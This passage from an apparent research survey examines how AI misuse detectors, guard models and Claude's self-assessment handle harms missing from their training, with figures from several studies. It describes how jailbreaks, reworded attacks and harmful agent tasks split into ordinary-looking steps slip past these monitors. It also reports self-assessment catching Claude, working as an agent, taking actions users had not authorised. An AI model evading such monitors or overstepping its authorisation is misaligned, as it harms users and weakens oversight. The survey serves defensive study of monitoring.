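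The second estimator also uses an unlabelled sample of live traffic, in which familiar and unfamiliar requests are mixed. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to tell the familiar training data from the live sample. Its output gives an estimate of P_mix(x)/P_in(x), where P_mix is the distribution of the live sample.
2. Take a small set of requests that are certainly familiar, such as a random part of the training data. On these P_out(x) is zero, so the average estimate equals π, the share of the live sample that is familiar.
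3. Recover the wanted ratio from P_out(x)/P_in(x) = (P_mix(x)/P_in(x) − π)/(1 − π).

Nobody has to label or even find the unfamiliar requests. But the last step divides by 1 − π, which magnifies errors when unfamiliar requests are rare. If they make up one request in 1,000, an error of 0.001 in the first estimate changes the final ratio by 1, even though a ratio of 0.25 was enough to make the system abstain in the example above.

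Narasimhan and colleagues tested both estimators on images. They measured performance by the area under the risk-coverage curve, counting both misclassified familiar images and accepted unfamiliar ones as errors. Lower scores are better. In one test, the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday objects, and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of house numbers. Plain confidence scored 0.318, two versions of the first estimator scored 0.223 and 0.204, and the second estimator, trained on a mixture that included other kinds of unfamiliar image, scored 0.289. When the mixture included the same kind of unfamiliar image as the test, the second estimator was often the best. On images of textures it scored 0.218, against 0.402 for plain confidence.

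With ImageNet, a larger collection, as the familiar data, the better version of the first estimator clearly improved on earlier methods for five of eight unfamiliar datasets. On one of the other three, it did worse than plain confidence, scoring 0.378 against 0.325 (lower is better). Narasimhan and colleagues attributed such failures to novelty scores that did not suit those datasets. Unfamiliar data also made up half of each main test set and at least a tenth of every live mixture, which is generous by the standards of misuse detection.

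### How Trust The Typical works

Ganguly and colleagues built a detector for text, called Trust The Typical, that uses no labels for harm. It corresponds to the density-only case of the combined rule. The method began as a detector for images, which Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues presented in *FORTE* (2024). The text version works as follows:

1. Collect about 40,000 safe prompts from public sets of instructions, such as Alpaca and Dolly. These form the reference set.
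2. Turn every prompt into three embeddings, one from each of three text encoders, and scale each embedding to length 1.
3. Compare a new prompt with its neighbours and compute four features for each encoder, which makes twelve numbers.
4. Fit a density model to the twelve numbers that safe prompts produce, and score the new prompt by how improbable its own twelve are.

The features depend on two kinds of ball in embedding space. Each reference prompt has a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference prompts, and the new prompt has one that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in its batch. The feature names "precision" and "recall" do not have their usual meanings here.

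| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the new prompt lies inside any reference prompt's ball |
| Density | How many reference balls contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's ball |
| Coverage | Whether the new prompt's ball contains any reference prompt |

The team splits the reference set in two and measures one half against the other to learn what these numbers look like for safe prompts. It then fits either a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the data.

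### What Trust The Typical detected

Ganguly and colleagues report two main measures. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher anomaly score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, which they define as the share of safe prompts the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones.

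The published figures do not seem to follow that definition. In a test with 46 jailbreaks and 250 safe prompts, the rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 jailbreaks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. On OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, the rate of 22.17% matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. The figures look like the share of harmful prompts that the detector misses when it lets 95% of safe prompts through. If so, the false-alarm rate is 5% in every case, and a detector with a published rate of 2% would flag one harmless prompt in 20, not one in 50.

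The table gives results for the support vector machine version. For each benchmark it also shows the trained guard or moderation service with the lowest published error rate.

| Benchmark | Trust The Typical: AUROC | Published error rate | Best trained system: AUROC | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.921 (Perspective API) | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 3.5% | 0.979 (Perspective API) | 10.7% |
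| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 0.971 (Perspective API) | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.867 (PolyGuard) | 66.5% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.807 (PolyGuard) | 72.7% |

These are strong results for a detector that has never seen a harmful example, at least on hate speech and AdvBench. Its advantage over trained systems is smaller than the headline comparison suggests. For OffensEval, Ganguly and colleagues compare their 2.0% with DuoGuard's 75.2%, but Perspective API did better than DuoGuard in the same test. On BeaverTails, the detector was not much better than chance. The safe and harmful prompts also came from different collections, so the scores may reflect differences between the collections rather than harm.

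The same approach, trained on general prompts, reached an AUROC above 0.995 on policy violations in computer code and human resources. On one set of toxic prompts in 14 languages, its AUROCs were between 0.977 and 0.982. For OR-Bench, the team trained the detector on 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts, so its training data included difficult harmless cases. It reached an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.931 for DuoGuard. About 1,000 safe examples were enough for an AUROC near 0.9 on most benchmarks.

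Ganguly and colleagues found that no method they tried did much better than chance on pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where they treated the replies people preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. The two sets overlapped heavily, and even the "safe" replies contained profanity. But the detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the 46 jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests as study questions. They conclude that the method depends on a clean sample of safe use, and suggest passing cases near the boundary to models that can reason about intent.

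Recall and coverage also cannot reveal the first request of a new family if it arrives alone, because both features depend on the other prompts in the batch. When many prompts of the same new kind arrive together, they are one another's nearest neighbours, so their balls are small and few safe reference prompts fall inside. But if a batch of n prompts contains just one novel prompt, its ball must extend to its k-th nearest ordinary prompt. The ordinary and reference prompts come from the same source, so the ball takes in reference prompts at the usual rate. Average recall is then k/n, the same value that Ganguly and colleagues prove for a safe prompt. The same argument applies to coverage.

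When the team ran the detector with only the two remaining features, precision and density, the published error rate was between 21% and 35%, compared with less than 2% with all four. The headline results therefore probably overstate how well the detector would find isolated requests in live traffic.

### Detectors that read a model's internal activations

Trust The Typical uses separate encoders, so it can run alongside any model. Two other label-free methods from 2026 read the model's own activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. Chen and colleagues read them at the end of the model's reply, so their method can alert a reviewer but cannot stop the model from starting to answer.

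They begin with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. In some of their models, it turns about 4,096 values into 16,384 features, of which roughly 100 are active at a time. Similar texts tend to activate the same features, a property they call local sparsity. The simpler of their two detectors groups about 206,000 safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often. It scores a new example by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, measured on those features. The other detector learns a separate set of features for each cluster and scores an example by how badly those features reconstruct its activation.

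The researchers tested both detectors on six models, using requests for harmful content, hateful text and adversarial attacks. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, they had average AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909. An ordinary Gaussian mixture on the raw activations reached 0.903, so local sparsity added little on average. A simple classifier trained on labelled harm scored between 0.972 and 0.993. Chen and colleagues regard the gap of roughly 0.04 to 0.08 as the trade-off for not having to know the harms in advance.

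The gap between label-free methods and the trained classifier appears wider at a fixed false-alarm rate. With 5% of safe examples flagged, the best label-free method for each of the five models caught between 45.7% and 72.5% of unsafe ones, while the trained classifier caught between 90.5% and 96.4%. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples of unsafe behaviour, so the comparison does not show how well it would detect a new family of harms.

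Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of a change in harmless traffic by adding two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the safe training data. The simpler detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models. A value below 0.5 means the detector usually gave harmless text a more suspicious score than unsafe text. The team then corrected the scores cluster by cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, and AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986. The correction worked because unsafe text and new harmless text fell into different clusters, but it required labelled examples of harm, which the method was meant to do without.

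Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, uses far less data. The detector, LatentBiopsy, needs only 200 safe prompts and reads the activation at the last word-piece of a prompt, before the model replies. It finds the direction c along which the safe activations vary most, then measures the angle between that direction and the activation f(x) of a new prompt:

θ(x) = arccos(f(x) · c / ‖f(x)‖).

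The score comes from a bell curve fitted to the angles of safe prompts, and it rises as θ(x) moves away from their average in either direction. Both directions matter because harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in one model family and smaller angles in the other. Scoring a prompt adds less than half a millisecond to the model's running time.

LatentBiopsy separated AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts from ordinary ones with AUROCs between 0.937 and 0.964 across six versions of two small Qwen models. It also separated the harmful prompts perfectly from 250 harmless prompts with aggressive wording. The results were almost the same for versions whose ability to refuse had been removed, which suggests the signal does not depend on refusal.

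However, the harmful prompts may have been unusually easy to recognise. In one chat model, their angles had a standard deviation of 0.03 radians, against 0.27 for ordinary prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks this is most likely because AdvBench's prompts share a narrow sentence pattern. If so, the detector may be responding to phrasing, and a new kind of harmful request in different words could produce an angle close to the safe average. Llorente-Saguer also chose the layer that worked best on the harmful test prompts, although results varied by less than 0.08 between layers. Nobody has yet tested LatentBiopsy in this way on other model families, or against attackers who try to keep the angle normal.

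## The case for models that read a policy and name unlisted harms

A language model can judge what a request would do instead of how unusual its wording is. For example, a capable model can infer that text written to trick shopping agents into overpaying would cause someone to lose money through deception, even if its training included no labelled example of that scheme. Supporters argue that general training has given such models a broad idea of harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post, argues that detecting misuse is a capability like any other, so developers should use more powerful models to catch subtle cases.

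A model that reads a policy can abstain by answering "harmful, but none of the listed categories" and proposing a name for the harm. Ordinary abstention leaves open whether the request is harmful. Here the model has judged that it is, so the operator can block the request and also send it to a reviewer. Chow's rule does not provide an answer for harms that fit none of the model's labels.

To give this answer, the model must correctly judge both that the request is harmful and that no listed category fits. Suppose that, for some new family of harmful requests, it gets the first judgment right 70% of the time and, when it does, gets the second right 60% of the time. It will then report 42% of the requests as a new harm, flag 28% under the wrong category, and pass 30% as safe.

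### How ProGuard learns to answer "none of these"

*ProGuard*, from December 2025, describes a guard model trained to give this answer for text, images and combinations of the two. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and also made a 3-billion-parameter version. They collected about 87,000 examples from existing datasets, split almost evenly among the three types, and wrote a taxonomy of 11 categories and 28 subcategories. Three open models each assigned a category to every unsafe example, and the developers kept a category if at least two models chose it.

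The taxonomy is part of the prompt, and the developers alter it for each training example. They shuffle the category codes, so that "C3" has no fixed meaning, and they remove some categories at random. The model must give the code of the correct category if it is still there, and otherwise propose a name of about four words. In the prompt, the developers tell the model not to force the content into an unrelated category.

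The model learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it generates answers and receives a numerical reward for each. It gets one point for judging the request correctly as safe or unsafe, and another for the reply if there is one. When either is unsafe, there is also a category reward:

- 0 if the model is wrong about whether the harm is on the list;
- 0.5 if it is right about that, plus another 0.5 for the correct code if the harm is listed;
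- 0.5 if it is right about that, plus up to 0.5 for a good name if the harm is not listed.

An answer in the wrong format earns nothing at all.

To score a proposed name, the developers wrote several synonyms for each category. "Fraud and Scams", for example, has "Deceptive Schemes and Tricks". A separate model measures how similar the proposed name is to each synonym. If s_max is the highest similarity and s_mean the average, the naming reward is

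max{(s_max − 0.7)/0.6, (s_mean − 0.6)/0.8, 0}.

The published equation has s_max in both fractions, but according to the explanation beside it, the second threshold applies to the mean. A name with a highest similarity of 0.85 and a mean of 0.70 earns 0.25, for a total category reward of 0.75. The lower threshold for the mean gives the model some credit for a name in roughly the right area. When human experts compared pairs of proposed names, they agreed with the reward's ranking more than 80% of the time in every category.

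### The test with half the categories removed

For each of seven benchmarks, the developers removed half of the categories at random and asked models whether a piece of unsafe content fitted any of the remaining categories. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Content | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | ProGuard 3B | ProGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
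| Aegis 2.0 | Text | 31.8 | 35.7 | 55.4 | 63.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Text | 27.5 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 67.9 |
| ProGuard's own | Text | 17.1 | 31.7 | 48.3 | 56.9 |
| BeaverTails-V | Text and image | 43.2 | 51.1 | 45.9 | 63.1 |
| ProGuard's own | Text and image | 30.4 | 43.0 | 50.2 | 60.3 |
| LlavaGuard | Image | 19.4 | 57.1 | 53.2 | 66.9 |
| ProGuard's own | Image | 15.0 | 48.4 | 53.6 | 57.6 |

The larger ProGuard model had the best score on every benchmark. ProGuard reports a headline improvement of 52.6% in detecting unlisted risks, which must be a relative gain because no gap in the table is that large. The two general models tended to force unsafe content into a listed category. Both were inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do this less.

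The test included no other guard models, but *ProGuard* does compare its models with several versions of LlamaGuard, Meta's guard model, on the easier task of choosing the right category from a full list. On ProGuard's own text taxonomy, its 7B model chose correctly 77.0% of the time and the best LlamaGuard 23.5%. On OpenAI's taxonomy, which neither model was built around, the scores were much closer, at 76.6% and 69.9%.

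Gemini did better than either on OpenAI's taxonomy, with 88.4%, but on the same benchmark it scored only 27.5 at detecting that the right category was missing. A model can evidently classify harms well and still fail to flag one that isn't on the list. This counts against the claim that general knowledge of harm is enough. It also suggests that training can help, because ProGuard improved on this skill without being better at classification.

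ProGuard's scores are still low in absolute terms. If half of the test examples belong to removed categories and F1 measures performance on the "unlisted" answer, a rule that always answered "unlisted" would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 66.7. The 7B model beats that on only two of the seven benchmarks. ProGuard's developers also consider the problem far from solved, and write that most models still struggle to tell listed from unlisted risks.

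Naming the unlisted harms was harder still. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, ProGuard's 7B model had average scores from 6 to 33 across the seven benchmarks, and Gemini had scores from 4 to 36. ProGuard scored higher than Gemini on five of the seven, but the scores were computed with the same naming reward used to train ProGuard.

The removed categories were also not new to the model. A category missing from one training prompt appeared in others, so the model was trained on named examples of every harm in its taxonomy. Three of the four outside benchmarks come from datasets that also supplied training examples. In one published example, the prompt lists no categories, and the user asks what unethical confinement practices a picture of a rusted cage might imply. ProGuard labels the request unsafe and names the harm "Animal Cruelty", but animal abuse is one of its 28 training subcategories,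 with "Cruelty to Animals" as a synonym. The flag may also be a false alarm, because the user seems to be asking about mistreatment, not how to commit it.

The half-removed test therefore measures only the second of the two judgments, which is whether a model notices a gap in a list. Testing whether the model would recognise an unfamiliar harm as harmful would require leaving whole topics out of training.

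### Guards that take a written policy

Other guard models read the operator's rules each time they judge a request. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes one built for user-defined policies, many of which don't concern the usual harms. Its 5,000 rules include requirements to use a company's preferred slogan and to get a user's consent before adding something to a database.

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested how well such guards follow policies unlike those in their training. The Nvidia researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuardMix, a set of labelled safety examples. One version learned to give only the label. Others learned from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, to write out their reasoning first. The researchers tested the models on custom policies from two collections. DynaGuardrail, a different project from DynaGuard, includes bans on financial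 and tax advice. CoSA includes settings that permit things a safety dataset would label harmful, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work.

| Model | Average F1, safety benchmarks | F1, DynaGuardrail | F1, CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, an existing guard | 0.832 | 0.604 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no guard training | 0.774 | 0.746 | 0.822 |
| Llama trained on labels only | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
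| Llama trained with full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| Llama trained with one sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 |

WildGuard did better than the untrained Llama model on ordinary benchmarks and worse on both sets of custom policies. Reasoning made little difference on ordinary benchmarks, but it raised the CoSA score from 0.818 to 0.882. Most of that gain disappeared when the model wrote only one sentence of reasoning, although one sentence was enough for the ordinary benchmarks. Reasoning seems to matter most when the policy contradicts what the guard learned in training. The model also needs few examples to learn to reason. A version trained on 500 scored 0.860 on CoSA.

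This is good evidence that an operator can cover a new harm family by describing it, without collecting labelled examples. The distilled classifier with seven fixed scores can't do that. But someone still has to know about a harm to describe it, so a written policy mainly shortens the time between discovering a harm and protecting against it. A broad rule, such as a ban on helping to deceive people or their software for money, could catch the shopping-agent scheme before anyone had thought of it, but it would also make the guard more likely to misjudge advertising, negotiation and fiction.

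A guard that reads its labels at run time may also have no way to report harms outside them. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, fast guard with 0.3 billion parameters that takes task and label descriptions as part of its input. Operators can combine the tasks it supports as they like. For harm, it has 14 categories and a "benign" label, and it returns every label with a probability of at least 0.5. If none reaches 0.5, it returns the most probable one.

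Suppose a request of a new kind scores 0.44 for fraud, 0.41 for benign and less for everything else. GLiGuard labels it fraud, and the rule that combines its outputs marks the request as unsafe. If the first two scores were swapped, the harm label would be benign. No label fits well in either case, so a system meant to find new harms should abstain. An operator could probably add this behaviour easily by sending such requests to review instead of taking the top label, though Zaratiana and colleagues do not test this.

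### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

In June 2026 Anthropic began using a method that asks the main model itself to look for misuse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain that after each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request,
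- what kind of harm it involves,
- how urgently a person should review it,
- whether Claude refused, and
- in one sentence, what led to the assessment.

The method takes little extra computation because the computer still holds the intermediate results from processing the conversation, so Claude doesn't have to process it again. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%. This lets Anthropic have a frontier model check every conversation, whereas the two-stage system that guards against weapons requests has to start with a much simpler probe.

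On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier, a model prompted for the task, had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

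The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so harms that both systems miss do not lower it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. Self-assessment recovers 624 of those, or 78%. If it also finds 20 of the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, its true recall is 64.4%. If the stronger classifier also decides which conversations count as harmless, those 20 finds will be recorded as false positives. A test of this kind can't measure how well a system finds harms that the reference classifier doesn't recognise, which are the harms abstention is supposed to find.

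The misuse that other methods missed is therefore more relevant evidence than the percentages. 凤凰网 gives two main examples. One API customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September the method also led to a group that was using Claude Code to automate scams in which the criminal first wins the victim's trust. These finds are important because other tools had overlooked them, but child abuse and fraud are long-known kinds of harm, so it is still unclear how well self-assessment finds new ones.

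The same account includes an example closer to a new family of harm. Self-assessment recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions the user had not authorised. A taxonomy of harmful requests could easily omit these cases, because the user had not asked for anything harmful. The one-sentence explanation would let Claude describe them in its own words. However, its training may favour existing labels, because according to 凤凰网, Claude was rewarded for choosing the correct category and subcategory.

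### Shared blind spots

Self-assessment relies on the model that has just answered the user. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a "circular dependency". If a jailbreak or an invented persona got the model to help, the same text is still in its context when it assesses the conversation. A small separate classifier may interpret the conversation less well, but the attacker's prompt has not already compromised it. O’Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check.

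Some evidence suggests that models are better at judging conversations than at responding to them. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* finds that frontier models lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning that a model may help with a request that it would call harmful if asked. It is therefore worth asking the model separately whether a request is harmful. The post recommends simple additions around the model for this reason.

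The results against determined attackers are less encouraging. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks immediately, it reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers who see a block can change their wording and try again. Anthropic therefore runs the method in the background, where users can't see its verdicts, and leaves investigation to its staff. This means the first people to try a new kind of misuse may get their answers before anyone reviews them.

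A second kind of blind spot can arise without an attacker. A model that has never learned that a kind of request is harmful will neither refuse it nor flag it afterwards. 凤凰网 says that Claude learned self-assessment from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and will miss whatever its teacher misses. A separate guard can have the same problem if it learned from the same teacher or the same public datasets. ProGuard's labels, for example, came from a vote of three models, which does not correct an error that all three share.

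The usual reply is that broader training reduces these blind spots. Sreedhar and colleagues found that guards had trouble adapting to custom policies, and proposed adding dialogue moderation data, which trains a model to keep a conversation within arbitrary topic limits. This teaches a guard to apply a rule it has just read, even one outside the familiar list of harms. Greater capability may also help. According to 凤凰网, the recall of self-assessment rose from about 16% to 96% across four model sizes, at the same 1% false-positive rate.

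That increase, though impressive, may not support the reply. If the models were again scored against a stronger classifier, a larger model could reach 96% by agreeing more closely with that classifier, including about what is harmless. Broader training is most likely to help with a family like the shopping-agent scheme, which is new in its details but recognisable as fraud. It is less likely to help when the harm depends on facts that neither the model nor its teacher has learned, such as a newly discovered danger in an ordinary chemical. The model would then have no basis for answering "harmful, but unlisted", and might be quite confident that the request was safe.

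## Is a classifier unsure about a harm it was never taught?

Low-confidence abstention can reveal a new harm family only if the classifier's scores for such requests fall in the review band. They may not, because confidence measures how much better one known label fits than the others. A request that fits every label poorly can still fit one much better than the rest, so abstention can fail even when the classifier has learned its training data perfectly.

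### How the probability of an unseen label disappears

Suppose a classifier trained on three labels (fraud, weapons and hate) receives a request that probably belongs to a fourth family, missing from its training data. Someone who knew all four families would assign probabilities of 0.90 to the novel family, 0.08 to fraud, and 0.01 each to weapons and hate. The classifier has no label for the novel family, so it divides the whole probability among its three labels in the same 8:1:1 ratio, giving 0.80 to fraud and 0.10 to each of the others. If it abstains only when its highest probability is below 0.75, it labels the request as fraud, although the true chance of fraud is 8%.

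In general, let L be the missing label and P_te(y|x) the true probability of label y in live traffic. A classifier trained on data without L learns

P_in(y|x) = P_te(y|x) / (1 − P_te(L|x)).

After the division, the output no longer reflects how likely the missing label was. A request with no chance of being novel, and true probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 for the known labels, produces the same output as the request above, so no threshold on that output can separate the two. More training examples of fraud, weapons and hate would not help, because they would bring the classifier's estimate closer to 0.80, not to 0.08. Recalibrating on fresh examples of the same three families would not help either.

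Narasimhan and colleagues give an extreme case in which the known labels are all equally likely. With three known labels, the classifier gives each a probability of one third, whether the request has a 1% or a 99% chance of being novel. A rule based on confidence therefore abstains on all such requests if its threshold is above one third, and on none if it is below.

### The best rule when a label is missing

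The combined rule for label doubt and unfamiliarity also covers this problem, and Narasimhan and colleagues work out what it becomes when the unfamiliar requests are those with label L. They simplify by giving no weight to confusion among the known labels, so the only errors are abstaining on a familiar request and deciding a novel one. The system should then abstain when

P_te(L|x) > t*, with t* = z/(1 + z) and z = c_in · π_L / (c_out · (1 − π_L)),

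where c_in and c_out are the two penalties, and π_L is the share of traffic with the missing label. The penalties apply to error rates within each group, which is why π_L appears. If a needless abstention costs a and a decision on a novel request costs b, counted per request, the threshold reduces to t* = a/(a + b). With equal costs it is 0.5, so the system abstains when the request is more likely than not to be novel.

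That rule uses a number the classifier doesn't have. To compare it with Chow's rule, Narasimhan and colleagues rewrite it in terms of the classifier's own confidence:

1. P_te(L|x) > t* means that 1 − P_te(L|x) is smaller than 1 − t*.
2. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result. So the true probability of the most likely known label, divided by 1 − P_te(L|x), is greater than the same probability divided by 1 − t*.
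3. By the formula for P_in, the first of those two quotients is the classifier's confidence.

The system should therefore abstain when

max P_in(y|x) > max P_te(y|x) / (1 − t*),

where both maxima run over the known labels. Chow's rule abstains when confidence is too low. This one abstains when confidence is too high relative to the true probability. With t* at 0.5, it abstains when the missing label has caused the classifier to more than double the probability of its top label. In the fraud example, the probability has grown tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.80.

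The table compares the two rules on four invented requests.

| Request | True chance of being novel | True chance of top known label | Classifier's confidence | Chow's rule, threshold 0.75 | Best rule, t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fraud | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Verdict | Verdict |
| Either fraud or weapons | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Abstain | Verdict |
| Novel, somewhat like fraud | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.80 | Verdict | Abstain |
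| Novel, equally unlike all three | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.33 | Abstain | Abstain |

The best rule labels the second request, rather than abstaining, only because this version of the problem leaves out confusion between known labels. An operator who cares about those mistakes would want to abstain on that request too.

An operator can't fix the problem by reversing Chow's rule to abstain at high confidence, because that would send the clear fraud case to reviewers first. The right threshold varies by request and depends on the true probability, which nobody can calculate without knowing about the missing family.

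Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that for any confidence threshold, there is some distribution of requests on which the confidence rule always makes the wrong decision. This is less damaging to abstention than it sounds. With three known labels and a threshold of 0.75, the proof's example is a stream of requests that are almost certainly familiar but equally likely to have any of the three labels. The classifier abstains on all of them when it should decide them all, which wastes reviewers' time but hides no new harm. To miss a new harm at that threshold, the classifier's confidence in one known label must reach 0.75, as it does for fraud in the third row of the table. The proof also doesn't show how often real requests resemble those in its example.

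Other measures of confidence have the same weakness. Some systems use the highest raw score before the classifier converts its scores to probabilities, and others use the gap between the two highest probabilities. Neither contains information about the missing family. In a simulation with four clusters of points, one left out of training, Narasimhan and colleagues found that points from the missing cluster tended to receive higher confidence and higher raw scores than familiar points.

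### When the only labels are "harmful" and "safe"

A classifier with only the labels "harmful" and "safe" also leaves out the new family's probability, because it has learned "harmful" from known families only. Let n be the probability that a request belongs to the new harm family, h the probability that it belongs to a known one, and s the probability that it is safe. The true probability of harm is n + h, but a classifier trained without the new family learns h/(h + s).

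With n = 0.90, h = 0.01 and s = 0.09, the true probability of harm is 0.91, but the classifier estimates it at 0.10. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.75, it labels the request "safe" with 90% confidence. This error is worse than labelling the request fraud, because the system then answers the user.

If a missed harm counts as 1,000 times as bad as a review, the review band starts at 0.001, so a request with an estimate of 0.10 goes to a reviewer. But a request that resembles ordinary work can score below 0.001. The shopping-agent request, for example, may look much like a shop owner's request for a product description that software can read. If only one in 5,000 such requests in the training data was harmful, the classifier's estimate is 0.0002, and the request passes. That estimate would be perfectly calibrated for past traffic, and would be wrong only because people have begun to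 use the same kind of wording for something new.

Confidence can even be highest where the training data are sparsest. In a simple example, a single number x describes each request. Safe and harmful training requests are equally common and form bell curves around −1 and +1 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that a request is harmful is then 1/(1 + e^(−2x)).

| Position x | Probability of harm | Training data nearby |
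|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Plenty, of both kinds |
| −1 | 0.12 | Plenty, mostly safe |
| −5 | 0.00005 | Almost none |

At −5, the curve for safe requests has fallen to about one three-thousandth of its peak. The classifier therefore has hardly any evidence there, yet it gives the request a probability near 1 of being safe. Reviewers instead receive the requests near 0, which the training data cover well. Narasimhan and colleagues use a similar picture to show how doubt about a label differs from unfamiliarity.

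If a classifier scores each harm category separately, its scores do not have to add up to 1, so it need not exaggerate the probability of fraud in this way. But all of its scores can be low at once, and if it has no separate score for "safe", it then passes the request.

### Guards on topics missing from their training

These arguments show that a classifier's confidence can be unreliable, but real guards may do better than the examples suggest. Most begin as language models, and their general training may let them recognise a harm that their safety training left out.

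Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested this directly. Their guard uses a small language model to judge whether a prompt is safe and to mark the words that explain the verdict. They trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, the set of labelled safety examples that Nvidia's researchers also used, and another after removing every example of four randomly chosen topics. Both versions used the same two labels, safe and unsafe. The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts for each topic.

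| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Removing the training examples made almost no difference on three of the four topics. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the guard has learned general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising each topic's vocabulary. This result is the best evidence here that a guard can recognise a harm family without labelled examples of it.

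The result for copyright is much weaker. If the test prompts for each topic are all unsafe, as the description of the experiment suggests, precision is 100% and the F1 score depends only on recall, the share of unsafe prompts the guard catches. The drop in F1 from 87.3 to 62.2 would then mean that recall on copyright prompts fell from about 77% to about 45%.

A likely reason for the difference is that the remaining training data included topics closely related to the other three. After Islam and Surdeanu removed disinformation campaigns, the data still contained a topic for material harm caused by misinformation. It also still contained cyberattacks and hate speech, whose prompts often share vocabulary with fraud and violence. Copyright has no obviously related topic, and a request for the full text of a novel contains few words that would sound dangerous in any other setting.

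High recall on a topic missing from training is good for protection, but the developer cannot tell from it that the topic is new. Abstention can reveal that only if the guard is unsure about at least some of the requests.

### Harm made of ordinary-looking steps

The results were far worse in a test where the harmful requests looked like routine work. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,653 tasks for AI agents that can operate a computer. Each task has a harmful goal, such as stealing data or deleting files, but its steps seem reasonable one by one. In a typical task, the agent has to debug or maintain software by filling in missing content, and the only content that makes the software work also causes the harm.

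The researchers gave four guards the written steps, without showing them what an agent did in response. They began with the first step alone and added the others in order. The table shows how many tasks each guard marked as unsafe.

| Guard | First step only | First three steps | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 4.1% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 2.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
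| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 1.4% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.9% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The first step may well be harmless by itself, so the low figures for it are not really errors. But even when the guards saw the whole task, they still missed between 73% and 85%. The three sizes of Qwen3Guard had almost the same results, so Feng and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the training data, not the model's size.

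These results differ from those of Islam and Surdeanu mainly because the harmful requests resemble different things. A prompt about violence usually states its purpose in words that also appear in other harmful prompts, so a guard can recognise it even if its training data contained nothing on violence. An AgentHazard task resembles an everyday, harmless software request. Its harm comes from how the steps combine, so it contains little of the openly harmful wording that a guard has learned to detect.

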